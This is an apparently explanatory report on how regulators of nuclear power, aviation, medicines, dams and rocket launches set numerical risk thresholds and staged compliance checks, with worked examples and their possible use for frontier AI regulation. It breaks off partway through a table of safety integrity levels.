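# Staged compliance checks and acceptable risk thresholds in regulating high-risk AI systems

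## How regulators control dangerous technologies with risk limits and staged checks

Governments allow companies to run nuclear reactors, fly passengers and sell medicines, even though these activities sometimes kill people. The conditions they attach follow much the same pattern across industries. A public authority decides how much risk it will accept, then turns that limit into minimum requirements specific enough for engineers to design to and inspectors to check. Officials, or outside reviewers they recognise, check compliance in stages, first when the company has a design, then while it builds, and then for as long as it operates. A company that fails a check can lose its permission to continue, and in some cases it faces fines or prosecution.

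Researchers and lawmakers now argue over whether this pattern would suit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. They draw heavily on nuclear power, aviation and medicine, and on terms that safety engineers use more strictly than other people do.

### Risk, hazard and harm

Much of that vocabulary comes from technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. Severity is how bad the harm would be. EU product-safety guidelines, which the UK product regulator OPSS cites, sort injuries into four grades, from those that first aid can treat to lasting damage or death. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. For the tank, the probability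 depends on how likely a leak is, how often people are nearby, and whether they could get away in time. Moving the tank out of town therefore reduces the risk without changing the hazard.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and it is never zero. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable" and discourage using the word "safe" loosely. For example, they recommend the name "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", which buyers may take as a promise of complete protection. Someone has to decide what risk is tolerable, because measurement alone cannot determine it. The decision depends on society's current values, cost and what engineers can achieve, and it needs review when new technology or knowledge makes a further reduction in risk affordable.

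A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be before an activity counts as unacceptable. Most existing limits for AI concern a model's abilities or the computation used to train it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a risk threshold that would limit how much a system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

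Because inspectors can check a wall, a valve or a test record but cannot observe a probability of one in a million, regulators also write minimum requirements, fixed rules that every design or operator must meet whatever the estimated risk. Under the older rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), anyone who applies to build a reactor must submit the main criteria for its design. The General Design Criteria "establish the minimum requirements" for those criteria, according to the notice with which the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added the list to the rules.

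A newer American rule, Part 53 of the US nuclear regulations, contains most of the pattern in one text. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, and applicants may choose it in place of the older rules. *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an applicant's analysis to satisfy risk objectives "acceptable to" the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the Commission decides what figure is acceptable. The applicant must then provide design features that meet the criteria. Under *Design and Analysis Requirements*, in the online edition of the code (eCFR), the applicant must demonstrate that each feature works as intended, using analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination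 of these. The plant also needs a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways a system can fail and combines their probabilities and consequences, or another systematic evaluation of its risks. The operator must update that work at least every five years until the plant closes permanently.

### Rules about designs and rules about outcomes

A regulator can tell a company what to build or what to achieve. The NRC explains the difference with skydiving. A design rule would specify the device that opens the parachute. A rule about results would require only that the parachute open above 5,000 feet, so the company could use a ripcord, an automatic device or something else.

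Real rulebooks mix rules about means with rules about outcomes. Lawyers describe Part 53 as flexible, but designers who use it must choose noncombustible and fire-resistant materials wherever practical, which is a rule about means. The same chapter also sets a numerical limit on an outcome for nuclear fuel outside a running reactor. An operator that wants to do without one kind of alarm system must keep the fuel's multiplication factor below 0.95, at 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence. The factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and at 1 a chain reaction sustains itself. The label "performance-based" adds some confusion because, as the US National Academies point out, people use it both for rules that fix an outcome and for rules that require a company to run a system for managing its own risks.

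The choice of rule affects who has to prove what. Under a design rule, the company only has to show that it fitted the specified part. The regulator had to judge whether that part was enough to prevent an accident when it wrote the rule. To punish a company, the regulator must show that a rule applied and that the company broke it, which can be hard. *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012) describes a dispute that followed a disaster at BP's Texas City refinery. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to make certain improvements. BP's lawyers replied that a standard for pressure-relief valves was only an industry recommendation, and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either.

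Under an outcome rule, the company picks the method and has to show that it works. This is easy for a parachute, which anyone can watch open, but much harder when the company must show that an accident will happen less than once in a million years, because the proof has to come largely from analysis. Several industries ask for that analysis as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers produce safety cases too.

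In the safety case regimes that Hopkins describes, an operator has no licence to operate unless the regulator accepts its safety case. These regimes keep some prescriptive rules, because the operator must name the technical standards it will follow and the regulator can then enforce them. Most also require the operator to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the operator must take a further precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the gain. Under such a duty, the argument over Texas City would have been about whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable, and the formal status of an industry recommendation would have helped BP much less.

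Shifting the burden of proof works only if someone competent reviews the safety case. A British Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and its safety case had missed the hazards that led to the crash. The air force had approved the safety case internally, with no outside regulator to challenge it. The accident review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Hopkins concludes that a regulator needs experts who can talk to a company's risk managers as equals, and that it must pay them much more than regulators traditionally do. The paper grew out of a talk meant to explain the approach to a doubtful American audience. It argues from cases like these and does not compare accident rates under the two kinds of regime.

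### Checks before there is any danger

A staged check is a compliance check tied to a point in a technology's life, such as design, construction or operation. Some staged checks are hold points, which a company must pass before it may continue work. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies heavily on hold points. *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), ONR's guidance for inspectors, describes a hold point as a stage beyond which the company "shall not proceed until released by ONR".

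For example, ONR licensed the site of the Hinkley Point C power station in Somerset in December 2012. In October 2016 it told the company building the station to seek consent before pouring the first concrete important to nuclear safety, according to ONR's *Commencement of First Nuclear Safety Concrete at Hinkley Point C*. This pour is usually the first major hold point for a new British reactor. ONR releases the hold point after assessing a site-specific safety report, according to its slides *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024).

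ONR checks at the concrete-pouring stage, even though wet concrete poses no radiological danger, because construction can rule out later changes. Its guidance gives preventing "the foreclosure of options" as a reason. An engineer can thicken a wall on a drawing at almost no cost. Once the wall is built, the same change may cost so much that the company can reasonably argue under ALARP that the expense is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. An early check stops a company from creating that expense by building first and then using it to justify leaving the wall as it is.

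Hold points also differ in legal force. Some use powers in the 36 standard conditions of every British nuclear site licence, and a company that disobeys such a hold point commits an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Others rest on the company's own procedures, which give ONR a say that has no statutory basis. These are easier to adapt as a project changes, and ONR can still use its legal powers if a company ignores one.

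### What four industries share

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. It found that in all four, government agencies set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove they stay within it. Companies of the same type in one jurisdiction face the same rules. Inspectors or outside auditors check companies repeatedly, and monitoring continues after a product reaches the market or a plant starts up. Agencies commonly control entry with a licence that they can refuse or withdraw. Food is a partial exception, because in most countries a typical food business only has to register, and only certain kinds, such as processors of animal products, need a licence.

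The form of the limit varies much more. Behrens and Özcan cite an American threshold of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for the probability of core damage and a French one ten times stricter, while British regulators judge each plant individually and rely on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In US aviation, the probability of a critical system failure should stay below one in a billion flight hours. Food agencies set maximum levels for pesticide residues. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's risks against its benefit to patients, so a side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug, and the balance can change as reports from patients come in.

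Behrens and Özcan chose industries with well-developed regulation for their comparison, so they could identify what mature regimes have in common but could not test whether those features made the industries safe. Aviation already had licences, numerical limits and inspections when two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Investigators found that Boeing had not shared critical information about an automated flight-control feature with regulators or pilots. The regimes also developed in response to failures rather than through foresight. Modern drug regulation owes much to the thalidomide scandal of the 1950s and 60s, and the United States passed its safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

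### Per hour, per year, per demand

The figures from these industries are not directly comparable because they use different units. Aviation authorities count failures per flight hour, while nuclear regulators count them per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. For equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as a backup generator, engineers count failures per demand, meaning each time the equipment has to start.

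To get from a rate to the harm that people should expect, one multiplies the risk per unit of exposure by the amount of exposure. Take a failure with a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, and suppose that airlines fly 50 million hours a year:

0.000000001 failures per hour × 50,000,000 hours per year = 0.05 failures per year.

That is one failure every 20 years on average from that cause. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is just under 5 percent. Ten causes, each at the limit, would together produce a failure every two years on average. The limit controls the risk per hour of flight but does not cap the total number of failures, so if traffic doubled, the expected number would double too, even though every aircraft still met the limit.

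Comparing the nuclear and aviation limits by hourly rate alone can mislead. A year has 8,760 hours, so a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years is roughly one in 90 million per hour, about eleven times the aviation figure. However, a country with 100 reactors accumulates only 876,000 reactor-hours a year, so at that limit it should expect 0.01 cases of core damage a year, or one a century. The two limits also cover different events, since a damaged core need not release anything outside the plant.

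The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to one reactor or to a whole plant. If six reactors on one site each carry a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the neighbours face a risk of about six in 10,000 a year, and an earthquake could damage several reactors at once. Designers working under Part 53 must therefore account for the number of reactors on a site and the systems they share. When a failure rate is given per demand, the yearly risk depends on how often the equipment is needed. A generator that fails to start once in 1,000 attempts will fail about once a century if the plant needs it ten times a year, and about once in 10,000 years if the plant needs it once a decade.

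### How a frontier AI model is made and used

Behrens and Özcan found that the usual roles of regulator and developer were reversed in AI. In late 2024, when the field ran largely on voluntary commitments, developers chose their own limits and tests, and government institutes examined models only where developers volunteered access. AI models also have a different life cycle from reactors or aircraft.

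The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models, which in October 2023 were mainly very large neural networks. A developer trains such a network for weeks or months, using thousands of chips to adjust billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text and other data well, and saves intermediate copies along the way. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, check the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and try to break its safeguards. They can test the intermediate copies as well as the finished model. The developer's employees often start using the model before any public release, for instance to write software or do research. This internal deployment carries its own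 risks, since thieves can steal a model before any customer has seen it. The developer may then keep the weights and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Or it may publish the weights, after which anyone can run and alter a copy and nobody can recall it. After either kind of release, developers retrain the model, adjust its safeguards and connect it to new tools. Other people also modify it if the weights are public, so the system in use six months after release may differ from the one the testers examined.

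## How an acceptable probability of failure is chosen

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours dates from the 1960s, when British officials were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They started from the accident rate at the time and divided it into shares. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later adopted the figure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance for manufacturers, gives the derivation in an appendix.

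The officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they wanted all such accidents together to stay below one in ten million hours. To check that total, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the officials thought impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

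1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

All three inputs are round numbers, and the officials chose the last one for convenience. If an aircraft had 200 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total probability of failure would be twice what they intended. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still treats the figure as approximate, so a manufacturer whose estimate is three times the limit can still count as meeting it.

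The binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The FAA explains the term as not expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a single failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would cause an average of 0.06 accidents over the life of the fleet. That fits the FAA's description, but a hundred such conditions would cause an average of six accidents.

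Less severe failures may happen more often, and the permitted rate falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
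| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA excludes some equipment from this scheme. Escape slides and emergency lighting matter only in an evacuation, and the agency found that evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate a probability. It instead requires the equipment to have particular design features or pass reliability demonstrations.

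The FAA defends the Concorde values on the grounds that aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. It adds that the values are not goals for the accident rate. This safety record is good evidence for the rules as a whole, but we cannot tell from it how much the values contributed, because manufacturers also had to ensure that no single failure could cause a catastrophe.

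### A thousandth of the risk people already run

The NRC based the safety goals in its 1986 policy statement on the risks Americans already faced, because it had no long accident record from which to derive them. It decided that people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and it took "significant" to mean more than 0.1 percent of the existing risk.

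For prompt deaths, meaning deaths soon after an accident from very high doses of radiation, the comparison is with all other fatal accidents. Those killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal for an average person living within a mile of the plant is

0.0005 per year × 0.001 = 0.0000005 per year, or 5 in 10 million.

Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 people a year. Taking 0.1 percent of that rate also gives the limit for cancer deaths due to the plant, which is 2 in a million a year, averaged over people within ten miles. The background rates came from statistics, but the Commission had to choose the 0.1 percent, and choosing 1 percent would have made both goals ten times looser.

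Engineers find it hard to check a design against a goal of this kind. They have to estimate how often the reactor core would suffer damage, whether the containment building would then fail, which way the wind would carry the radioactive material, how fast people would leave, and how many would die of the dose they received. Uncertainty grows at each step, and the later steps depend on the site more than on the reactor. The Commission therefore endorsed a simpler benchmark in 1990, a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A plant at that benchmark meets the goal for prompt deaths as long as core damage, when it happens, has no more than a 1 in 200 chance of killing the average close neighbour:

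0.0001 × 0.005 = 0.0000005.

NRC staff also use a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, in which much radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. In a 2007 study of rules for future reactors, they estimated that such a release would have about a 3 percent chance of killing the average person within a mile. Multiplying the two probabilities gives that person a risk of death of about 3 in 10 million a year, slightly below the goal.

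For a plant with a strong containment building or few neighbours, the core damage benchmark is stricter than the goal. Half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but nobody died of radiation soon afterwards. A bigger problem with the goals is that they count only deaths. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt radiation deaths, so a similar accident would barely count against the prompt-death goal. The goals also do not bind individual plants. American law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and the Commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether its rules are strict enough.

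### An upper limit, a lower level and a duty in between

British regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable. For either group, a risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, the operator has a legal duty to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, published this scheme in 1988 as *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. The 2026 draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guidance for its inspectors, repeats these values.

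HSE based the upper limits on experience in industry. The limit for workers was close to the death rate in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and HSE made the limit for the public ten times lower. Because the limits refer to actual death rates, ONR wants operators to compare them with realistic estimates of risk, without the pessimistic assumptions that engineers often add for safety.

In practice, the ALARP duty turns on what counts as a grossly disproportionate cost. Suppose that a new cooling system would halve the yearly probability of an accident that would kill 100 people, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, and that the plant will run for 60 years. The expected saving is

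100 deaths × 0.000005 per year × 60 years = 0.03 deaths.

If officials value preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system at any higher price. In the 1980s, HSE suggested to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station that for high risks to the public, the cost might have to reach ten times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate. On that view, the operator must pay up to £600,000 and may refuse to pay £1 million. Engineers cannot supply the factor of ten or the value placed on a life, and the answer depends heavily on both.

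No statute defines "grossly disproportionate". The phrase comes from case law, and Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) recounts how the UK's highest court examined the test in 2011. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises a statutory definition that would apply to employers in the nuclear industry.

The upper limit is not an automatic cut-off either. An old plant designed to earlier standards may exceed it. ONR lets such a plant continue operating only if the operator has a plan to reduce the risk and can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting down the plant or restricting its operation.

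A yearly limit also allows operators to average a short period of high risk over the whole year. If a repair raises the risk to a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year but lasts only a month, it adds about 1 in 12,000 to that year's total, which on its own is below the public limit. ONR's inspectors should not accept that calculation as the whole justification. They should also ask how the operator would recover if the repair went wrong, and watch for operators that keep extending a supposedly short period.

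### When one accident could kill many people

These British limits all apply to individual risk, the chance that an accident kills a particular person in a year. Two chemical plants can impose the same individual risk on their neighbours even if one has 50 neighbours and the other 50,000. Several regulators separately limit societal risk, the chance that one accident kills a given number of people.

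The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns hundreds of dams in the American West, multiplies the yearly probability that a dam fails by the number of people the flood would probably kill. Under its 2011 guidelines for protecting the public, the case for repairs grows stronger once the result exceeds 0.001 deaths a year. The tolerated probability of failure is therefore ten times lower for a dam whose failure would kill ten times as many people. The Bureau also looks for a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 a year, regardless of how many people are downstream.

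Dutch officials adopted a steeper rule for industrial sites that handle dangerous substances. Their guide value is 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | Reclamation, tolerated yearly frequency | Dutch guide value, tolerated yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
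| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

At the American limit, the expected number of deaths is the same in every row, one per thousand years. Under the Dutch rule it shrinks as accidents get bigger, so officials treat 1,000 deaths at once as far worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Supporters of a steep rule point out that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and end public trust in an industry. But each victim loses just as much whether or not others die on the same day, and a country that spends heavily to prevent rare disasters may save fewer lives than if it spent the same money on common accidents. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander also object, in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), that a site can fail the test because it crosses the line at one point, although its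 expected number of deaths is lower than that of a site that passes.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has one rule of this type. Under its draft, the yearly risk of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000. If the risk is below 1 in 10 million, inspectors stop looking for improvements. The 1 in 100,000 figure happens to match the Bureau's for 100 deaths, but ONR has no stricter figure for accidents that kill 1,000 or 10,000 people.

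### Rocket launches

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, for which it sets numerical risk limits in binding regulations. For each launch, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public must not exceed 0.0001, or one per 10,000 launches. The chance that the launch kills or seriously injures any individual member of the public must not exceed 1 in a million. For workers at neighbouring launch sites, the limit on individual risk is 1 in 100,000.

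Until 2016 the FAA limited expected casualties to 30 per million launches from each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and blast. It then combined the limits, which added up to 90 per million, and rounded the total up to 100 because it considered the estimates too uncertain to support more than one significant figure. The earlier limits came from military test ranges, which cited an assurance given to Congress in 1949 that missiles would be no more dangerous than ordinary aircraft flying overhead.

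The total risk rises with traffic, as it does under the limit per flight hour. If 200 launches a year were all at the limit, the public should expect one casualty every 50 years on average. Someone exposed to the maximum individual risk from 100 launches a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. The British upper limit is the same figure but counts only deaths. A frequent small accident and a rare large one can also produce the same number of expected casualties, so the FAA requires separate protection against high-consequence events, such as a system that can end a failing flight before the rocket reaches a populated area.

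### How safe is safe enough?

Regulators have defended these numbers by pointing to everyday dangers, past performance, cost, or the consent of the people at risk. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to give the subject a scientific basis in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance of risk and benefit through long trial and error, so analysts could infer the public's preferences from accident statistics. For activities such as driving, flying, hunting and smoking, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefit, measured as either what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income.

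Starr drew three conclusions from these figures. People accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them, as a power company does. The risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seem to judge risks against the death rate from disease, and are reluctant to accept imposed risks close to that rate.

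The method appealed to engineers because it relied on what people did rather than what they told pollsters. However, its results were fragile. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found quite different relationships between risk and benefit. The method's assumption that past death rates show what risks people approved of is also doubtful, since people may tolerate a dangerous road because they do not know how dangerous it is or cannot afford to live elsewhere.

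For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's idea that society had already settled on an acceptable balance. They did agree that greater benefits justify greater risks, and they wanted stricter standards for risks that people do not choose. They also cared whether people understood and could control the risk. The sample was too small and unrepresentative for its ratings to serve as a national standard, but the study is good evidence that accident statistics alone do not show what people find acceptable.

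In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a book that grew out of work for the NRC, Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept a risk only as part of an option. They choose the option because its risks, costs and benefits, taken together, look better than those of the alternatives. No single number can therefore define acceptable risk for every decision. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year may be reasonable if the alternative is a coal plant that kills more people, but unreasonable if a slightly more expensive design would remove it.

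This argument counts against using a threshold alone and favours the British approach, which combines an upper limit with a duty to keep looking for improvements. It is a weaker reason to abandon thresholds, because companies need to know the standard before they spend billions on a design. An inspector who weighed every alternative afresh for each plant could also easily treat similar companies differently.

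Comparing a risk with everyday risks has a related weakness. The UK government calls ONR's target for public radiation doses from nuclear sites, 0.02 millisieverts a year, overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The comparison shows that the dose is small, but not whether a company should be free to add it, since most of the 2.6 comes from nature and medicine, and patients benefit from their scans. The government's better argument is that upgrades to meet the target bring no health benefit and the public pays for them.

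Consent would answer many of these objections if regulators could obtain it. A patient can read about a drug's side effects and refuse it, but regulators cannot give every neighbour of a reactor a veto or ask future residents. They use rough substitutes for consent instead. Both the British limits and the American launch rules allow workers ten times the individual risk allowed for members of the public, on the grounds that workers know about the danger and are paid to be there.

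### Who decides, and who is asked

If no calculation can settle the number, whoever sets it is making a political choice, even if that person is an engineer. Officials have sometimes acknowledged this. At a workshop the NRC held while preparing its safety goals, one question listed under social impact and value judgement was what degree of safety is "mandatory or desirable". Early numerical proposals had come from outside the agency, and an NRC history lists those of the Electric Power Research Institute (the research body of the American electricity companies) and the reactor designer General Atomic. The five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, published a provisional version in 1983, evaluated it and adopted the final goals in 1986. The public could comment, but Congress did not vote on the 0.1 percent figure.

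The public has less opportunity to influence the threshold in aviation. Experts chose the figure of one in a billion decades ago, and it appears in non-binding guidance. When the FAA wanted to update the rule and harmonise it with Europe's, it gave the task to an advisory committee and announced this in a public notice. The FAA must also invite comments before it changes a binding rule, as it did for the launch limits. The Bureau of Reclamation sets the guidelines for its own dams, so it both judges the risk and pays for the repairs.

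Britain's risk figures came out of public debate. After chairing the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish its thinking on risk for discussion, which it did in the 1988 paper. ONR says its accident targets, which are not legal limits, draw on arguments at public inquiries and on government policy statements.

In 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, challenged this arrangement. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) proposed that ministers, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. The government agreed to convene an expert panel, which was to report by June 2026 on how the nuclear industry should apply the 1988 framework. The democratic argument for the proposal is that ministers, unlike regulators, answer to voters. But the same ministers want more reactors built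 quickly and plan to give ONR a statutory duty to further growth, climate and security goals.

ONR (2026) opened a consultation on its new principles on 27 July, while it was still waiting for the panel's findings. The draft replaces "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. It raises several of the levels, including the one for yearly public doses in normal operation, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. Anyone could respond until 18 September, and ONR planned to publish the final text by the end of the year. ONR asked respondents directly about the raised levels. It did not ask specifically about the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but respondents could comment on it in their own words.

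Critics doubt that a regulator can set such levels impartially while working closely with the companies it regulates. In November 2026, ONR's chief executive signed a joint letter to the chancellor on behalf of a new forum of nuclear industry chief executives. The letter described existing regulation as too slow. *Former nuclear chief inspector 'uncomfortable' with letter sent to chancellor* (Pashby, 2026) quotes a former ONR chief inspector, who objected that a regulator cannot have "a shared purpose" with the industry it regulates.

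## How a safety target becomes requirements on a design

Engineers turn a limit of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years into specific requirements, such as how many pumps a reactor needs and how reliable each must be. They estimate how often a proposed design would fail, find the parts that contribute most to the total, and set a requirement for each part. They make the estimate mainly with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

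### From a lost power line to a yearly frequency

A PRA begins with the outcome engineers want to prevent, which for a reactor is usually damage to the fuel in the core. As the NRC describes the procedure, analysts list the initiating events that could lead to that outcome, such as a broken cooling pipe or a loss of power from the grid, and estimate how often each occurs. They then assume one of these events has happened and trace what could follow.

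They do this with an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a system has to respond. For a loss of grid power, the first branch shows whether backup generator A starts, and the next shows whether generator B does. Each path through the tree, called a sequence, ends in either a safe recovery or core damage.

Analysts find the probability at each branch by drawing a fault tree, which traces the failure of one system back to its possible causes. Suppose a generator fails to start if its battery is flat (4 times in 1,000 attempts), its fuel valve is shut (3 in 1,000) or its starter motor is broken (3 in 1,000). Any one of these faults is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities and gets about 1 in 100. If a system fails only when two parts both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

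Now suppose that the plant loses grid power once in 100 years, and that the core suffers damage if neither generator starts. If the two generators fail independently, the frequency of this sequence is

0.01 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year, or one in a million.

The analysts repeat the calculation for every sequence that ends in core damage and add the frequencies to get a total for the plant. They must avoid counting the same event twice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives the example of a loss of grid power that also stops the normal flow of water to the plant's boilers. A careless analyst might count this as two events.

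### When the backup fails for the same reason

The multiplication above relies on the assumption that a failure of one generator makes a failure of the other no more likely. Real generators often come from the same manufacturer, burn the same fuel and depend on the same maintenance crew. Suppose that 10 percent of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.001 per demand, and each generator fails for reasons of its own with a probability of 0.009:

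0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081 per demand

0.01 per year × 0.001081 = 0.0000108 per year, or about 1.1 in 100,000.

That is about eleven times the first answer, and it misses a target of 1 in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes. A third identical generator would hardly help if the same causes disabled all three, leaving the frequency very slightly above the target. Cutting the shared fraction from 10 to 5 percent would lower the frequency to about 0.6 in 100,000 with only two generators. Designers therefore try to make backups different from each other and put them in separate places. But analysts have to estimate the shared fraction from sparse records of past failures, and in this example the design passes if they estimate 5 percent but fails if they estimate 10.

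The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the buildings that housed most of them. Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators could still supply power. Two others survived, but the water had ruined the switchgear that carried their electricity to the reactors. Three cores melted. Multiplying the failure rates of the individual generators would have made such a loss seem practically impossible.

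Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can account for a flood that disables everything at once, as long as someone enters the flood as an initiating event with a realistic frequency. In 2008, staff at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres there. Managers asked for further study and did not build defences against it.

### The first big study

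The NRC had learned to be careful with PRA totals long before Fukushima. In 1975 it published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

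Critics attacked both the number and the comparison, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. It also found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and the group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

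Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. The accident did much to restore the method's reputation, because the study had identified this kind of weakness, even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk.

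Later experience gives a rough check on the total. By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, fewer than one core should have melted, but at least five had, in three accidents. The comparison is not quite fair to Rasmussen, since Chernobyl had a very different design from the two plants he studied, and the three cores at Fukushima melted for the same reason. But it supports the Lewis group's complaint about uncertainty. A PRA is more dependable for comparing parts of one design than for showing that the whole plant meets a very low limit.

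### Dividing the target among the parts

Once engineers have a model of the plant, they can work backward from the safety target to calculate how reliable each part has to be. Many industries do this with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software.

Suppose that the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high once every five years, and that the company will tolerate a burst tank once in 100,000 years. A relief valve fails to open once in 100 demands. Without any other protection, the tank would burst 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year. An automatic shutdown system must therefore fail no more often than

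0.00001 ÷ 0.002 = 0.005, or 5 times in 1,000 demands.

IEC 61508 sorts safety requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for systems that act rarely and another for systems in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand, for rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
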